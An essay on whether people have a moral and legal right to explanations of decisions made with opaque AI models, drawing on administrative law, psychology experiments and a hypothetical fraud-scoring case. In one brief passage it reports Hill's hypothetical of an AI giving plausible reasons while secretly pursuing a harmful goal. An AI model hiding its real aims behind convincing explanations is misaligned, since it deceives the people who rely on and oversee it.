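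Nobody has a right to all the information that would improve their choices, so the argument sets two conditions. Someone must be responsible for the person's ignorance or for informing her. The information must also matter to beliefs or goals that are important to her identity or way of life. Physicists have not wronged us by failing to discover everything about the Higgs particle, and a driver who misses a meeting because he didn't hear about a blocked roundabout has not lost control of his life. A patient who agrees to surgery without being told her chances of recovery meets both conditions.

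She has a right mainly to an account of reasons, and a causal explanation is not usually a substitute. A model has no reasons to give, but its users and developers can explain why they thought the inputs were relevant, and doctors can say why they trusted the result.

The argument also draws on a familiar account of why lying is wrong. In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. The lender agrees to a loan but ends up giving the money away, which he never agreed to do. Withholding reasons can have the same effect. A patient who consents to an operation without any idea why the doctor recommends it has not really chosen it.

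The comparison is strongest when the person still has a choice to make, and less helpful when the decision is final and they can only put up with it. Defenders of the argument also stretch it when they claim a right to know why a friend is late, which seems very similar to the case of the blocked roundabout.

A related argument from personal autonomy deals directly with decisions that people can no longer change. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a chance of a job with the Red Cross because a background check attributed to her a drug charge against a woman of the same name in Illinois. At least ten other companies had inaccurate reports about her, and she needed to know how they compiled them so that she could protect herself from the next one. Carmen Arroyo, by contrast, learned the basis of a decision too late for the information to do her much good. In 2015 an accident left her son Mikhail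 unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. The manager refused him because a screening product called CrimSAFE reported a disqualifying criminal record. The report did not include any details of the record, even for the manager, and Mikhail had never been convicted of anything.

On this argument, Arroyo still had a claim to an explanation, because autonomous people need to understand what happens to them as well as to act. Others may override the claim if they have good enough reasons. It usually requires only a general account of how the system works and its main weaknesses.

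Vredenburgh is less interested in explanations that people can't use. She notes that if there is no appeal, someone who is refused benefits cannot overturn the decision just by learning the reason for it. But it would be odd if an authority could avoid having to explain its decisions by abolishing appeals. Arroyo's claim seems real, though probably not strong enough on its own to justify an expensive system of explanations.

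### Three meanings of "derives"

People who say that the right to explanation derives from the duty to give reasons can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The claim that the duty to explain algorithmic decisions comes from the duty to give reasons may be historical, meaning that legislators modelled the new right on the old duty. We could check this by reading drafts and debates. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI*, legislators in Quebec also defended the right as a way to understand how machines work, a purpose Lord Mustill did not have to consider in *Doody*. The right's origins are therefore at least mixed. Its history would not settle the moral question, because a legislature can copy a sound rule into a setting where it makes no sense, or create a good rule without modelling it on an older one.

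They may instead mean that an existing legal duty applies to a new tool. A Danish authority that owes the parent reasons still owes them after it buys a fraud-risk model, just as it would if it had hired a consultant. This is the simplest derivation and needs no moral philosophy, but it doesn't extend the duty to new cases. It gives an applicant no right to reasons from a private bank, and in England it helps only where the official already had to give reasons.

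Or they may mean that both duties come from a deeper moral right. On this view, a judge and a bank must both explain their decisions because each has power over people who need to understand those decisions, and the bank's duty doesn't come from the judge's.

Vredenburgh's argument and the argument from deliberative agency both support the view that the two duties have a common source, and neither starts from what judges owe. Vredenburgh says her paper gives a moral grounding to existing legal protections, so on her account the law rests on the moral right. Defenders of the symmetry thesis derive the right to reasons in cases involving AI from a general right that people also hold against doctors, employers and friends.

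### The argument step by step

The two arguments differ in detail, but a common version would go like this:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to understand and respond to decisions that seriously affect them and that they cannot reasonably avoid.
2. This interest gives them a moral right to an explanation from whoever is responsible for the decision, provided that nothing else would protect the interest as well and the cost is tolerable.
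3. They do not lose this right because a machine did some or all of the deciding.
4. Authorities and firms use opaque models for some decisions of this kind, and could explain those decisions, or make them in some other way, at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore the decision-subjects have a moral right to an explanation of those decisions.

None of the premises refers to courts or officials. If a parliament repealed every legal duty to give reasons, the premises would be just as true or false as they are now, so the legal duty cannot be the source of the conclusion.

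The first premise is the least controversial. We think doctors should tell patients about the risks of a treatment, even though few patients refuse it after hearing them. Similarly, people can be owed explanations even if most would never read them, let alone act on them.

The second premise is much harder to establish, because an interest can be important without giving anyone a right to a particular way of protecting it. People have an important interest in safe bridges, and we protect it through inspections, without giving every driver the engineering calculations. Some critics reject the premise. *No right to an explanation* denies that people have a right to an explanation in most cases, and Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to one, though legality, fairness and trust can sometimes justify demanding explanations.

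The older duty is useful as evidence here. If there is a general moral right to explanation, we would expect societies to have recognised it first where power over individuals is most obvious, such as in courts and public offices. We would also expect lawyers' justifications for the duty to resemble the philosophical ones, and to some extent they do. Vredenburgh cites two from English law, that reasons give people guidance about future decisions and that they help people decide whether to appeal. These correspond closely to agency and accountability in her own argument. She also thinks that the due process requirement comes partly from the same worry about arbitrary decisions.

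Some legal scholars have reached a similar position from a different starting point. Kochan (2026) quotes Mashaw's argument from respect for the person to support an entitlement to reasons. *Justifying the culture of justification* defends a moral right to have the state justify any act that affects a person, based on everyone's status as a "justificatory agent". That right requires more than a statement of reasons, because the courts would also have to check that the act is justifiable.

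But the legal evidence is not very strong. Judges benefit when officials explain themselves, because explanations make decisions easier to review, and this accounts for much of the law without any moral right. English judges have also disagreed about how far the duty should go. In the *Child B* case, about a health authority's refusal to fund a child's treatment, Mr Justice Laws thought that the authority had to do more than "toll the bell of tight resources" and explain its priorities. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. If legal practice were our only evidence, we could just as well conclude that people have a right to reasons only when a judge needs them.

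Juries are a partial exception to the right Vredenburgh defends. A criminal trial is hierarchical and non-voluntary, the stakes are very high, and the jurors don't explain their verdict. But the defendant knows the charge and hears the evidence and the arguments about it, so he has much of what Vredenburgh calls for, including the rule and the case for applying it to him. Josef K. had none of this. The defendant still can't find out whether the jurors applied the rule properly.

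The third premise does not depend on the whole symmetry thesis. Someone who thinks that machines raise special concerns, and that their users owe *more* explanation than a human decision-maker would, can also accept the premise. Only someone who thinks that using a machine reduces the explanation owed would reject it. It's hard to see why using a machine would do so, because an authority could then escape its obligations by buying software.

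The fourth premise is partly empirical and may be true of some systems and false of others. Vredenburgh argues that explanations are not too burdensome to provide, because many legal systems already require them from employers, lenders and officials. This argument again uses existing law as evidence, which is reasonable for decisions that people make but gives weaker support for explaining opaque models, since these are harder to interpret than a human official's files. She says that algorithms are less burdensome to explain, because engineers have developed techniques for explaining them. But a post hoc explanation may not be faithful to the model, and she agrees that a misleading one could give people an illusion of understanding.

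Her fallback is to vary the standard with the stakes. When a decision distributes benefits, such as jobs, rough explanations may be enough, provided they leave the applicants on an equal footing. When a decision seriously harms people or withholds something they are entitled to, the right forbids opaque procedures that give them no opportunity to understand how to follow the rules. An authority making such decisions would not always have to abandon its model. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that opaque systems can still support high-risk decisions, as long as they don't reduce people to checking outputs and someone can explain the decision.

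### What the bank, the dating site and the parent's authority would owe

If the argument succeeds, it applies beyond public offices. A bank would have to explain why it refuses loans if people need credit to carry out their plans. Vredenburgh notes that American law already requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. How much detail the bank owes would depend on the society. If poorer students can't get an education without borrowing, mistakes matter more and explanations should be more personal. Each bank can say less where the government makes banks use several different scoring models, because someone rejected under one model may do better under another.

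The two philosophical arguments have different implications for dating sites. Vredenburgh's account implies that a site owes its users little if they can easily meet people elsewhere. The deliberative account makes the duty depend on whether the information matters to a user's way of life, and for many people few things matter more than whom they marry. It therefore seems to require an explanation even from a site that nobody has to use. This is a reason to prefer Vredenburgh's restriction of the right to non-voluntary institutions, at least if the right should not be too burdensome for others to respect.

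The parent's case is easier, because the allowance is an entitlement, the stakes are high and there is no other authority to ask. The parent would have the moral right even in a country without a legal duty to give reasons. The legal duty typically requires the authority to connect the statute to the facts of the claim. Vredenburgh's moral right can be satisfied with less about the individual case, but it may also require a defence of the rule itself. The authority would have to admit that it refuses claims that sufficiently resemble past claims marked as fraudulent, and explain why that is an appropriate way to decide whether a child needs care at home.

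## Whether people and machines should meet the same standard

If the duty to explain algorithmic decisions comes from the duty to give reasons, the authority should owe the parent the same explanation whether an official or a model assessed the claim. Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, made a similar proposal in 2017. They argued that the law should require an explanation of an AI system's decision wherever it would require one of a person's, and that the explanation should be of a similar kind. Decision-makers could use software to avoid giving reasons if the standard for machines were lower. A higher standard would make developers spend money, and perhaps accept less accurate systems, to produce explanations that the law does not require from people.

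The proposal depends on the view that the law requires only modest explanations from people. The group thought that a legally useful explanation has to answer at least one of three questions: which factors mattered most, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the outcome, and why two similar cases came out differently. These can be answered without tracing signals through a judge's neurons or numbers through a network. An engineer can change the model's inputs and watch the output. If she reruns the parent's claim, changing only the postcode, and the score falls from 0.71 to 0.52, which is below the threshold, then the postcode made the difference.

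The group would test a post hoc explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's. The explanation counts as locally faithful if the two agree on the case in question and on slightly altered versions of it. If they agree on 93 out of 100 such versions, a regulator knows how far to rely on the explanation and can examine the seven where they differ. Because the test compares only outputs, a locally faithful explanation may still not be faithful to how the model reached its decision.

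Doshi-Velez and colleagues expected the standards for people and machines to diverge eventually, because different things are difficult for each. A doctor can usually explain a diagnosis later, even if nobody asked her at the time, but engineers can reconstruct a system's decision only if its designers made it store the necessary data. Explaining the decision may also be difficult if a lawyer asks about a factor that nobody anticipated. However, engineers can rerun a model exactly, and it is not subject to social pressure, so the group saw no need to shield it from questions as the law shields juries. They were only partly right about social pressure, because it can affect a model through its training data. The authority's model learned from claims that investigators had marked as fraudulent, so if managers were pressing the investigators to find fraud, that pressure affected the model's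 scores.

They offered all this "for the present", when there was little data on what explanations would cost. Since then, the dispute has been more about whether the human standard is a sensible benchmark than about cost.

### How well people know their own reasons

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspected that critics of opaque algorithms were applying a double standard and asking too much of machines, possibly because they overestimated how transparent people are. People often decide on a hunch and supply the reasons afterwards.

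Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". Experimenters showed people two photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Then, by sleight of hand, they handed over the photograph the person had *not* chosen and asked why the person had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and they sincerely explained a choice they had never made. If officials are like this, one could tell the parent in good faith that the claim failed because of the specialist's report, when the real cause was something else.

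Judges may not do much better. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, argues that the predominant strand of American judicial reasoning violates the norms of principled legal reasoning. He traces the violations to the same mental processes that allow people to make complex decisions. Having to write down reasons might restrain a judge's biases, but there is too little empirical research on reason-giving to credit the older duty with this benefit.

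Zerilli and colleagues also argue that justifications of algorithmic decisions should take the same form as the justifications people give each other. People usually explain actions by taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", which means treating something as an agent with beliefs and aims. For example, we say that a bank manager refused a loan because she thought the applicant would not repay it, without describing her brain. In their view, the inner architecture of the software is usually just as irrelevant to justifying its decisions.

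In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if that is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The psychology can't support the second premise on its own. Someone who learns that officials often don't know why they refuse claims might well conclude that officials need closer checking too, since raising the lower standard would also remove the double standard. To rule out that conclusion, Zerilli and colleagues must also claim that what we now ask of people is good enough, and choice blindness is hardly evidence for that.

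### Reasons to ask more of machines

One argument for holding machines to a higher standard is that they can malfunction in ways that can't be explained in terms of beliefs and aims. Suppose the child's date of birth is missing from the parent's claim, and the software reads the blank as 1 January 1900. We accept explanations like "The model found the claim suspicious" when they are about people, but this one wouldn't help anyone fix the fault, because that requires examining how the system works. This argument covers only malfunctions, but the authority may not know it has one until somebody examines the system.

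Privacy is another argument for demanding more of machines than of people. We have reasons not to look too deeply into an official's mind that are unrelated to what the person affected by the decision needs to know. An authority can't read its staff's diaries to find out whether they meant what they wrote, and American courts generally refuse to investigate what an official was thinking. A model has no private life, and though its owner may have trade secrets, those are a commercial interest and don't deserve the same protection. So even if examining the official more closely would benefit the parent as much as examining the model, it may be permissible to demand this only for the model.

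Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but says machines' opacity is more dangerous. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so the hidden part of human decision-making is fairly uniform and we have long experience of it. AI systems develop quickly, from very different data and with different goals. Hill borrows an extreme example from writers who fear that an AI might carry out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. No human official would do this, however unclear their motives, but a machine that could give plausible reasons for its decisions might still be working towards such an outcome, and its reasons would help to hide that.

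His other example is discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues had responded to worries about biased algorithms by arguing that people are biased too, and that we could require software upgrades just as we require professionals to keep up their training. Hill thinks this is a powerful reply to the worry that machines will be racist in the same ways as people, but it doesn't address the worry that they will be racist in new ways, which nobody yet knows how to look for.

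This seems true of AI systems in general, but less clearly true of a particular one. The authority's fraud model applies the same calculation to every claim, which forty officials in different offices could not be relied on to do, and engineers can test it on thousands of invented claims before using it on a real one. A hidden flaw would also affect every claim, so this uniformity makes testing more urgent as well as easier.

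The arguments from malfunction and danger mostly support letting engineers, auditors and regulators inspect the system. They give much less support to sending the parent a different kind of letter. An authority could owe the parent the same reasons for a decision made by software as for one made by an official, and still owe a regulator far more access to its software than to its officials' thoughts.

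### Whether people come to follow the reasons they give

Some also dispute the first premise. They accept that people often invent reasons after the event, but point out that stating a reason can influence later decisions. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of work experience. If she then hires somebody with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. People learn to expect such criticism and adjust their behaviour to fit what they have said. The recruiter's stated reason therefore becomes a better guide to her later decisions, even though it may have been false about the first.

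Follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments support this. When experimenters showed people the same two faces again, those who had missed the switch tended to pick the face they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, people rated a political statement, and experimenters then falsely told some of them that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many believed this and argued for that view. Their change in attitude was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

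By contrast, a post hoc explanation produced by software does not affect the model it describes. If a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and age is correlated with ethnicity in the records, the explanation might cite age instead. The software would then repeat the error for other prisoners until a programmer noticed.

The same defenders argue that even a human hunch can come from good reasons. An experienced doctor may be sure of a diagnosis but unable to say why, because the reasons she learned as a student have become habit. They say a machine-learning system never started from such reasons. But they concede that people also absorb stereotypes this way, and they claim only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's. They know of no study that has directly compared how well explanations of human and machine decisions predict later decisions.

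Self-regulation fits well with Schauer's comparison between giving a reason and making a promise. An official who has given the parent a reason is more likely to apply it to the next family, so the duty to give reasons does some good even if the official invented the reason. But it doesn't help the first family, whose claim failed for some other cause. The political experiment is also a rather alarming model for public administration. Its participants ended up committed to opinions that somebody had tricked them into, and an official who gives a bad reason may similarly keep applying it.

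The contrast with machines is also less sharp because the authority that sends the letter can hold itself to an explanation, even though the software cannot. The authority can retrain the model or overrule scores that conflict with what it has told earlier claimants. If it does neither, people may misplace their trust, because they are used to reasons that come with a commitment and may assume that a sentence generated by software comes with one too.

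### Experiments on reasons and perceived fairness

The philosophical dispute is about what explanations people are owed. Researchers have also tested how people react to explanations, usually by describing an invented decision and asking how fair it seems.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in Britain for *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asking about unfavourable automated decisions on matters such as loans, promotions and car insurance. The title comes from a participant who objected to judging a man by the success rate of people like him. Others were content with a refusal if the explanation showed what the applicant could change, such as earning £2,000 more or asking for a smaller loan.

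The researchers then ran two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw either no explanations or explanations of a single type, and the type made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people saw four types side by side for the same applicant, and the differences were clear. People disliked explanations that cited a similar past customer. In one of these explanations, the insurer refuses Sarah its cheapest rate and tells her about Claire, a similar driver who had an accident the following year. Counterfactual explanations did consistently better. The first experiment is probably closer to ordinary life, because most people who are refused something get one letter and have nothing to compare it with.

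Binns's team did not include any human deciders, so their results can't show whether people apply a double standard. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared human and machine deciders, using 4,250 participants who matched the German population in age, gender and education. (The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2026, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam.) Every participant read about three public decisions: whether an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne could move to Hamburg to be near his sister, whether a mother could get her daughter a place at a bilingual daycare centre, and whether a graduate could take a master's degree in psychology.

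Half of the participants saw letters with an official's signature, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the daycare case, one version refused the place without giving a reason. A placebo version added that the authority allocated places under the "applicable regulations". A third version gave the general rule that allocation depended on the capacity of the chosen centres. The last two versions also applied this rule to the mother. The causal version told her that the centres she had named were full, and the counterfactual version told her that she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away.

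Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of reason added, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
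| Causal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

People rated automated decisions about 0.4 points lower than human ones overall. The gap was more than 0.47 points when the letter gave no reasons, a placebo or only the general rule. It shrank to 0.21 with a counterfactual reason and 0.17 with a causal one, because individual reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more. With individual reasons, the gap almost disappeared in the university case but remained significant in the daycare case. The effects were moderate. Within each of the three cases, the type of letter, the decider and the participant's characteristics together explained 7 to 12 percent of the variation in ratings.

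People seem to judge machines more harshly, but much of the difference disappears when the letter deals with the individual case. Henning and Langenbach point out that some legal systems instead hold machines to a lower standard. Germany's administrative procedure code, for example, makes an exception for automated decisions in its duty to give reasons.

The result is only limited evidence about opaque models. The mother's "causal" letter states a rule and the fact that brings her under it, which is close to what administrative law already expects of officials. In her case the cause of the refusal was also its justification. The researchers note that they chose decisions with clear criteria, and that they don't know how well reasons would work where a decision involves discretion or rests on correlations. A truthful letter about the parent's fraud score would have to cite correlations.

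### Human involvement and the placebo

Several experiments have tested whether people consider algorithmic decisions fairer when a human makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human, but combining the two closed the gap, even when the human barely looked at the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges less fair than human judges but viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones.

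Earlier work by Langenbach suggested that people care how much the human does. In a Latest Thinking video on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, he reports that people considered a procedure fairest when humans used an algorithm but stayed highly involved. If the newer result holds, an authority could win most of the same approval with an official who only clicks "confirm". Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", because nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

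The placebo letters raise the same problem for reasons. The mother learned nothing from being told that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, since an authority is always supposed to do that, yet the statement made the refusal seem fairer. In the university case, when a human had decided, the placebo letter did about as well as the letter with individual reasons and better than the one with the general rule. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the rule may have put people off because it was long and complicated.

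Governments have good reason to care about these ratings, because people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to accept the decision and obey the law. But the ratings measure perceived fairness, and a decision can seem fair without being fair. Binns's team invented their explanations and said they were not testing whether an explanation conveyed a model's actual logic, so a false explanation could have scored just as well as a faithful one.

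A placebo explanation would also fail every legal test described earlier, since it gives none of the facts of the case. If the duty to give reasons were meant to reassure people, an authority could largely meet it with one well-chosen sentence, and the people it reassured most would be the least likely to appeal. A better way to test explanations would be to plant errors in some of the decisions, such as reliance on a specialist's report two years out of date, and count how many people find them after reading each kind of letter.

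## Giving lawful reasons for a decision that rests on an opaque model

The authority's letter to the parent gave only the score and the threshold. Suppose the official who signed it now wants to give a proper answer and asks an engineer why the claim scored 0.71.

### Two true explanations of the score

The engineer uses a post hoc method that compares the parent's claim with a reference claim from a small household that has never moved or filed a form late. The model gives the reference claim a score of 0.30. The method attributes the remaining 0.41 of the parent's score to the inputs on which the two claims differ: 0.18 to late filings, 0.15 to address changes and 0.08 to household size. The engineer also reruns the parent's claim as if the family had never moved. The score falls to 0.56, which is below the threshold of 0.60, so she can also give the counterfactual explanation that the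 authority would not have refused the allowance if the family had not moved.

The official could have chosen a different factor. If the parent had filed every form on time, the score would have been 0.53. Household size is the only factor that would not have changed the decision on its own, because without it the score is still 0.63. If the official mentions only the address changes, the parent won't learn that filing on time would also have been enough.

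The official can't give the engineer's findings as the ground for the refusal, even if they are true of the model, because the family's moves and late forms have no bearing on whether the child needs care at home. The family may have moved to find a flat without stairs, and missed deadlines because the child was in hospital. The authority hasn't even found that the parent lied.

But the engineer's findings would greatly help the parent on appeal, because they show that the authority refused the claim based on facts outside the statutory test. Relying on such facts is one of the failings the US Supreme Court listed in *State Farm*. So a causal explanation that is useless as a statement of reasons can still be good evidence that the authority had no lawful reason.

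### Whether the explanation is faithful

Real explanations of models are often less reliable than this one, partly because two models that work differently can produce the same list of contributions. Suppose another model adds 0.10 for late filings, 0.07 for address changes, and another 0.16 only when a claim has both. A method that splits the joint amount equally would credit late filings with 0.18 and address changes with 0.15, as before. But if the family had never moved, this model would give a score of 0.48, compared with 0.56 under the first model, because the joint amount would disappear as well. With a threshold of 0.50, the moves would have changed the outcome under this model but not under the first. The engineer can't tell this from the list and has to rerun the claim without the moves.

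Some computer scientists oppose any use of post hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions because they doubt the explanations are faithful to the model. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, describe this dispute as unresolved.

Strandburg gives one example where such explanations worked and another that shows what they can miss. In the first, researchers trained a model to tell wolves from dogs in photographs. Nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, so the model learned to identify wolves by the snow. After seeing approximate explanations of the model's outputs, nearly all the people in the study noticed this.

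The other example is a deep learning model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk, and did very well in tests. Researchers also built a less accurate model that they could read, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely sent these patients to intensive care, so most recovered. The deep learning model had learned from the same data and presumably had the same flaw, but the researchers could not have found it there. It might also have learned other dangerous patterns that the readable model had not.

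People could spot the problem with the snow because they already knew what a wolf looks like. An official who reads "address changes: 0.15" has no similar knowledge of what a fraudulent claim looks like, so even a faithful explanation may not help him see that something is wrong.

### A lawful letter that conceals the score

The official could also fail in the opposite way. He searches the file for a ground that the statute does recognise, finds the specialist's report that the child could attend a day centre, and writes that care at home is therefore not necessary. The letter states the rule, the facts and the connection between them. But he looked for a ground only because the score was 0.71. With a score of 0.40, he would have granted the allowance on the same report.

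This letter may contain a good justification for the refusal, but it conceals what led to the decision. The parent may spend months getting a new report and then apply again. The model will flag the new claim for the same late forms and address changes, and another official will look for another reason to refuse it.

An auditor with access to the authority's records might detect this, although nobody could from a single letter. Suppose that last year 50 claims included a report that the child could attend a day centre. The authority refused 19 of the 20 that scored above 0.60 and granted 27 of the 30 that scored below it. Since all 50 claims included such a report, the reports can't explain the difference, but the auditor would still have to check whether the two groups differed in some other way that could lawfully justify it.

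Sarid and Ben-Zvi say the letter is missing the official's "motivating reason", the consideration he acted on, believing that it supported the decision. They distinguish this from causes in the brain and from reasons that actually support an action. For example, someone who is lactose intolerant may refuse a cake because he wrongly believes it contains milk. That belief is his motivating reason, even though the cake would not have harmed him.

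In their view, administrative law is about motivating reasons. Their main example is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court reviewed a decision to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", and the Court looked beyond the official record to find the agency's actual reasoning.

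But American courts do this only when there are strong signs of bad faith, and an official who relies on a score may be sincere. Fink (2021), in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Access to Justice*, describes "automation bias", people's tendency to treat an algorithm's suggestion as authoritative and neglect other information. An authority may then have a justification to offer, but it amounts to "because the machine said so". Our official may honestly believe that the day centre persuaded him, when he would have given the report little weight without the score.

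### Whether the existing duty is enough

Some European scholars of administrative law think that the existing duty to give reasons can deal with AI, and that authorities need not explain how a model works. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they compare a model's mathematics to the activity in a caseworker's brain, which no authority has ever had to describe. Even a completely accurate account of either might not connect the decision to its legal basis, and people need that connection to challenge the decision.

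These scholars also argue that keeping one standard leaves the authority fully responsible for its decisions, however it produced them, and lets people question it in ordinary language. In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), a case that did not involve AI, the UK Supreme Court similarly said that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure behind the decision.

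They are right that a description of the model is not a statement of reasons, but someone may still need to examine the model. Danish law, which is their starting point, requires the stated reasons to be truthful. An official who cites the day centre when the decision was based on the score breaks that requirement, and the parent may be able to prove it only with evidence about how the authority used the model. The existing standard may well be enough, but the care authority doesn't meet it.

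The same scholars propose a way of using machine learning that would make honest reasons easier to give. A system trained on past decisions would write drafts, and a senior official would make the final decisions. In one version, the authority randomly sends some cases to the system for drafting and the rest to human staff. In the other, which they call an "administrative Turing test", the system and a human both draft a decision in the same case. The senior official doesn't know which draft is which, and works from the more convincing one. (The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine could be said to think if a questioner could not tell its answers from a person's.)

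In both versions, people still write some of the decisions from scratch. Otherwise the system would learn either from its own output or only from old data, and might not reflect, for example, a change in how doctors diagnose a child's condition.

This arrangement is much better than the care authority's. The official decides by assessing a legal argument, so there is a good chance that he acted on the grounds given in the letter. However, the blind comparison tests only which draft is more convincing. Unless the official also reads the file, he could choose a well-written draft that misstates the medical evidence over a clumsy but accurate one.

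Galetta and Hofmann (2023), in *Evolving AI based automation*, also think that existing principles of EU law can hold automated administration to account. Legislators can specify in detail how a system should work, and authorities and courts can review its output. Detailed reasons are central to their approach, which would require authorities to program their systems to fit the principles of good administration.

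Fink and Finck (2022), in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, are less confident. They concluded that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions, but that it leaves a number of aspects unclear. Fink had earlier pointed out that the courts had not settled how detailed the reasons must be when an authority relied on AI, or what that requires of the system's design. She did not want to leave these questions to litigation, because people need the answers to know whether they can challenge a decision.

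Under the EU court's ruling in *Elf Aquitaine*, a statement of reasons must tell people enough to know whether the decision may contain an error. The letter about the day centre looks complete but fails this test. To address automation bias, Fink would consider requiring the authority to tell people how it took other information and alternative outcomes into account. That would help here, because the official would have to explain what he made of the parent's own evidence, which is harder to do after the fact if he never weighed it.

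Fink, both alone and with Finck, wrote about a draft of the EU's AI Act. The Act is now law, but Lancos (2026), in *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe*, still finds the protection fragmented.

### Disclosing how a judge used AI

The law could require decision-makers to say how they used AI, in addition to giving their legal reasons. Under one proposal, European judges would disclose which system they used and at what stage, whether it changed their first view of the case, how they checked its output, and which parts of the judgment it wrote. They would also explain in general terms how the system works. UNESCO's guidelines for courts already recommend much of this.

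Requiring judges to explain the model raises serious objections. Most judges lack the training to do this, and pages of technical detail could bury the legal reasoning. Writing the explanation could use up the time that the system saved. The requirement might also make judges answer for faults that are the responsibility of the company that built the system. Brazil and Mexico already impose a stricter duty to give reasons, and losing parties there often appeal simply because they disagree with the reasoning.

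These objections apply mostly to the technical part of the proposal. An official needs no technical knowledge to write, "The claim had a fraud score of 0.71, and I would otherwise have granted it." The parent would learn more from that sentence than from any list of contributions. But the official has little incentive to write it, and if he suffers from automation bias, he may not know that it is true.

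### What the parent loses

Sarid and Ben-Zvi see a problem even when nobody conceals anything. Like Mashaw, they hold that an authority respects people as rational agents by giving them reasons. Human decision-makers can usually report the considerations they acted on, but an opaque model produces only a prediction. When an authority relies on that prediction, the parent can't fully understand why the state used its power in this case.

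This argument depends heavily on people knowing their own reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that people sometimes unknowingly give false reasons, but they regard these as mistakes in particular cases that don't make human reasoning mysterious in general. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that such mistakes are easier to produce than Sarid and Ben-Zvi assume. Still, the parent can ask an official what he made of the specialist's report, and can say so if his answer makes no sense.

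They also deny that an authority can make up for the loss by explaining the model's design. An administrator who refuses a benefit without saying why might describe how she got her job, which laws govern her appointment and what she does to avoid bias. All of this may be true and reassuring, but it doesn't explain the refusal. They think that describing a model's training data and testing also fails to explain a decision based on the model.

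The authority might reply that it does have a reason, which is that the model is usually right. Philosophers would call this a second-order reason, because it supports relying on the model's judgment without showing what supports that judgment. Agencies can legitimately act on such reasons when they have exhausted the evidence and still have to decide, for instance by choosing the more cautious option. Sarid and Ben-Zvi answer that the evidence has not been exhausted in a case like this, because the model has supposedly found something in the parent's file that makes fraud more likely, and the authority acts on it without being able to say what it is.

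They think faster and more accurate decisions may often outweigh the loss, and they don't conclude that authorities must stop using opaque models. They also think the legal position is better when a statute expressly tells officials to use such a tool, because an official can then explain how using it fulfils her duty. If the care statute provided for fraud scores, the parent could no longer object that the authority had invented its own test, but still wouldn't know what in the file had counted against the claim.

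Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry that if decisions based on opaque models become common, people could come to experience the state as a mysterious force, even if its decisions are more accurate than before. This would reverse what the sociologist Max Weber called "disenchantment", the growing conviction that people could, if they wished, find out how the things that govern their lives work. Bureaucracy contributed to this conviction because officials are supposed to act on grounds that others can follow. Sarid and Ben-Zvi present the reversal only as a possibility, and admit that it's hard to say how many opaque decisions it would take.

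### Reasons for adopting the model

Strandburg is more concerned with the decision to use a model. An authority that adopts one is in effect making a rule, and it can explain much of that rule even if nobody can follow the calculation. It can say which part of the decision it has automated, what the model predicts, which facts the model uses, and how officials should combine the output with other evidence. It can also record where the training data came from and how well the model did in tests. Where American law requires agencies to publish and explain their rules, Strandburg would apply the same requirements to these choices, and would not accept trade secrecy as a reason for withholding them.

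The care authority would have trouble defending its choices, because its model predicts whether an investigator would mark a claim as fraudulent, not whether a child needs care at home, and its officials treat a high score as settling the matter. The authority could instead use the scores only to pick out claims for closer checking, and have an official decide each one on the medical evidence without seeing the score. The official's letter could then truthfully give that evidence as the reason for the decision. Families with high scores would still face more scrutiny, and the authority would have to justify that too.

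The authority would also have to explain why it needed an opaque model. Several American police forces have used an opaque system, COMPAS, to predict reoffending, but Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite research in which models that people can read were just as accurate.

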